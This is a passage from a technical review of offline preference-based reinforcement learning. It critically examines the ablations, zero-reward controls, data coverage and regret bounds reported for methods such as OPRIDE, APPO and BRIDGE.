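This is better evidence for pessimism than the comparison of APPO with other methods, because only one part changes at a time. With random pairs, lowering the discount factor added 12 points. Choosing pairs with the value-based rule added another 25. Choosing them by disagreement about rewards did no better than choosing at random, which supports the objection to OPRL's approach. However, about two thirds of the improvement over random pairs comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

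Too much pessimism also lowered scores. On four of the tasks, OPRIDE's average score was 71 when it lowered the discount factor for the most uncertain 10% of steps, 85 at 30%, and 74 at 50%. The main results use the 30% setting, which scored best on these same tasks, so they may slightly overstate OPRIDE's performance.

The paper also claims that penalizing the discount factor works better than penalizing rewards, with average scores of 83 and 47. But the figures for the reward penalty are identical to those in the second row of the table, where pairs are chosen at random. The fair comparison is between 47 and 58, the discount penalty's score when pairs are also chosen at random.

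On two tasks, additional labels raised the score but made little difference beyond 30. With 10, 20, 30 and 100 labels, the score was 50, 76, 79 and 80 on a hammering task, and 51, 77, 83 and 84 on a task that involves pushing an object. On a third task, pushing a coffee cup, the score rose only from 57 with 10 labels to 60 with 100.

Methods rank differently on different benchmarks. On the sweep task, Kang and Oh report that the Preference Transformer beat inverse preference learning by 43% to 27%, while Yang and colleagues report that it lost by 8 to 69. The two tests differ in their recordings, number of labels and measure of success, so neither result refutes the other. In the second benchmark, contrastive preference learning, which skips the reward, averaged 57 on ten tasks, almost the same as IDRL. OPRIDE's individual scores average 67, although the paper's table gives 65.

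### How much of the score comes from the labels?

An offline algorithm can do well even when its rewards are wrong, which Anqi Li and co-authors called the "survival instinct" of offline reinforcement learning. An algorithm that stays close to its data will partly imitate the behaviour recorded there, which may already be good. Similarly, the theory predicts that when the labels contain no information, a pessimistic learner that uses the behaviour policy as its reference gains nothing by departing from it.

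Yang and colleagues checked for this effect on seven Meta-World tasks by replacing the learned reward with zero, with random numbers, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. The next table shows the scores for these controls and for the other methods on the same tasks.

| Source of the reward | Average on seven tasks | Push | Soccer | Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE, 10 labels | 60 | 59 | 45 | 79 |
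| IDRL, 10 labels | 46 | 31 | 44 | 73 |
| Zero everywhere | 37 | 58 | 33 | 29 |
| Random numbers | 36 | 34 | 41 | 29 |
| Preference Transformer, 10 labels | 27 | 17 | 51 | 8 |
| True reward with the sign reversed | 18 | 5 | 44 | 25 |
| OPRL, 10 labels | 12 | 11 | 34 | 7 |

Training with a reward of zero uses no labels, yet it reaches about 60% of OPRIDE's average score. It also beats the Preference Transformer and OPRL, so on these tasks those two methods would have done better on average without their labels. A poorly estimated reward can be worse than none because it can steer the algorithm away from behaviour that already works.

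The usefulness of labels varies greatly between tasks. On the sweep task, OPRIDE's labels raise the score from 29 to 79. On the push task, they raise it by less than two points, which is within the reported variation between runs. On the soccer task, even the reversed reward does almost as well as OPRIDE, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method has learned what people want.

One of these controls is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. A reward of zero gives IQL no basis for favouring one recorded action over another, so it should imitate the data. But on the push task, the paper reports a score of 58 for IQL with zero reward and, in a separate table, about 1 for imitation. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, at least one of these scores is doubtful.

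Kang and Oh chose recordings that, they state, algorithms can't learn from when the rewards are random or constant. They rely on earlier work for this claim and don't report their own controls. If they're right, APPO's success rates depend more on the labels than many of the scores above do.

Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE with human labels on five Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per game, which OPRIDE selected. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 257 and IDRL scored 154. This shows that the method can work with images and imperfect human answers. But the results don't include a zero-reward control, so they don't show how much the labels contributed.

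### Do the experiments test coverage and horizon?

Neither paper varies coverage while keeping everything else fixed, and the way Yang and colleagues built their data hides the difference between step and trajectory coverage. Of the 1,000 recordings in each Meta-World dataset, 50 come from a scripted controller with noise added to its actions, and 950 come from a version of this controller that takes random actions 80% of the time.

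In those 950 recordings, the chance of following the controller for 50 steps in a row is about 0.2⁵⁰, or 10⁻³⁵, ignoring random actions that happen to match the controller's. With those recordings alone, the controller's trajectory coverage would be extremely poor. But the first 50 recordings are 5% of the data, so every trajectory is at least a twentieth as likely in the data as under the noisy controller. The noisy controller's trajectory coverage is therefore at most 20 for any horizon. Since the step and trajectory coverage ratios are both small, the experiments can't show whether good step coverage would have been enough without the near-expert recordings.

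Kang and Oh varied the number of recordings while keeping 1,000 labels. APPO's performance changed gradually, while the plain reward model's fluctuated. This tests the amount of data rather than its coverage, because a smaller random sample contains the same kinds of behaviour. The recordings also come from agents that were still learning, so the data mix many policies, whereas APPO's theorem assumes a single behaviour policy.

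The effect of the horizon is even harder to study with these results. Kang and Oh used only 25-step segments, and Yang and colleagues used only 50-step segments. The main prediction about long trajectories is saturation, which depends on how often people make mistakes, but Kang and Oh's simulated judge makes none. The judge also reports ties, whereas a person who had to choose between two equally good segments would pick one, and that single choice would not show that the two were close.

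A suitable experiment would use a judge that follows the BTL model, fix the number of labels, and vary only segment length. The 2017 comparison of clip lengths by Christiano and colleagues comes closer to this than either of the newer papers does.

### Starting with demonstrations

Some algorithms use offline data only to get started and then collect new trajectories. BRIDGE, the algorithm in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025), starts with expert demonstrations that contain neither rewards nor preference labels. It first imitates the expert and estimates the transition probabilities. It then keeps only policies that produce roughly the same distribution of trajectories as the imitation policy. Fewer policies remain as the number of demonstrations grows.

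In each of T online rounds, BRIDGE runs two of the remaining policies and asks a person which trajectory is better. It chooses them by almost the same rule that the ellipsoid implies for pairs of recordings. A pair's score is the norm of the difference between the policies' average feature vectors, weighted by the inverse of the covariance from earlier rounds, plus a bonus for policies whose transitions are uncertain. In the LL–RR example, this rule would favour LR and RL, unless the demonstrations had ruled them out.

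The regret, which is the total return lost during the T rounds, is at most of order

√T · √(log(1 + T/n)) + √T/√(n · p_min),

where p_min is the smallest nonzero visit probability under the expert's policy. For T = 100 and p_min = 0.01, this expression is about 18 with 100 demonstrations and about 2 with 10,000, before constants and further logarithms.

The regret goes to zero as n grows because the theorem assumes that the expert follows the best policy. With unlimited demonstrations, copying the expert would then be enough, without any comparisons. But if people prefer something the expert doesn't do, a large set of demonstrations could exclude the policy they want.

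The theorem's radius is also too large to use directly. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, it excludes no policy until there are about half a million demonstrations. Macuglia and colleagues nevertheless report lower regret in simulated control tasks than either imitation or online preference learning alone, which suggests the approach performs better than its bound guarantees.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, describes PSPL, an algorithm that starts from offline preferences and accounts for some raters being more reliable than others. It uses posterior sampling: it draws rewards and transition probabilities at random, favoring more plausible values, and acts as if they were true. Agnihotri proves bounds on the expected sub-optimality of the final policy.

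Random draws like these would be risky for a learner that had to commit to a policy immediately, but they help one that can still collect data. Working from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, OPRIDE seeks uncertainty when choosing which comparisons to request and avoids it when choosing the final policy.
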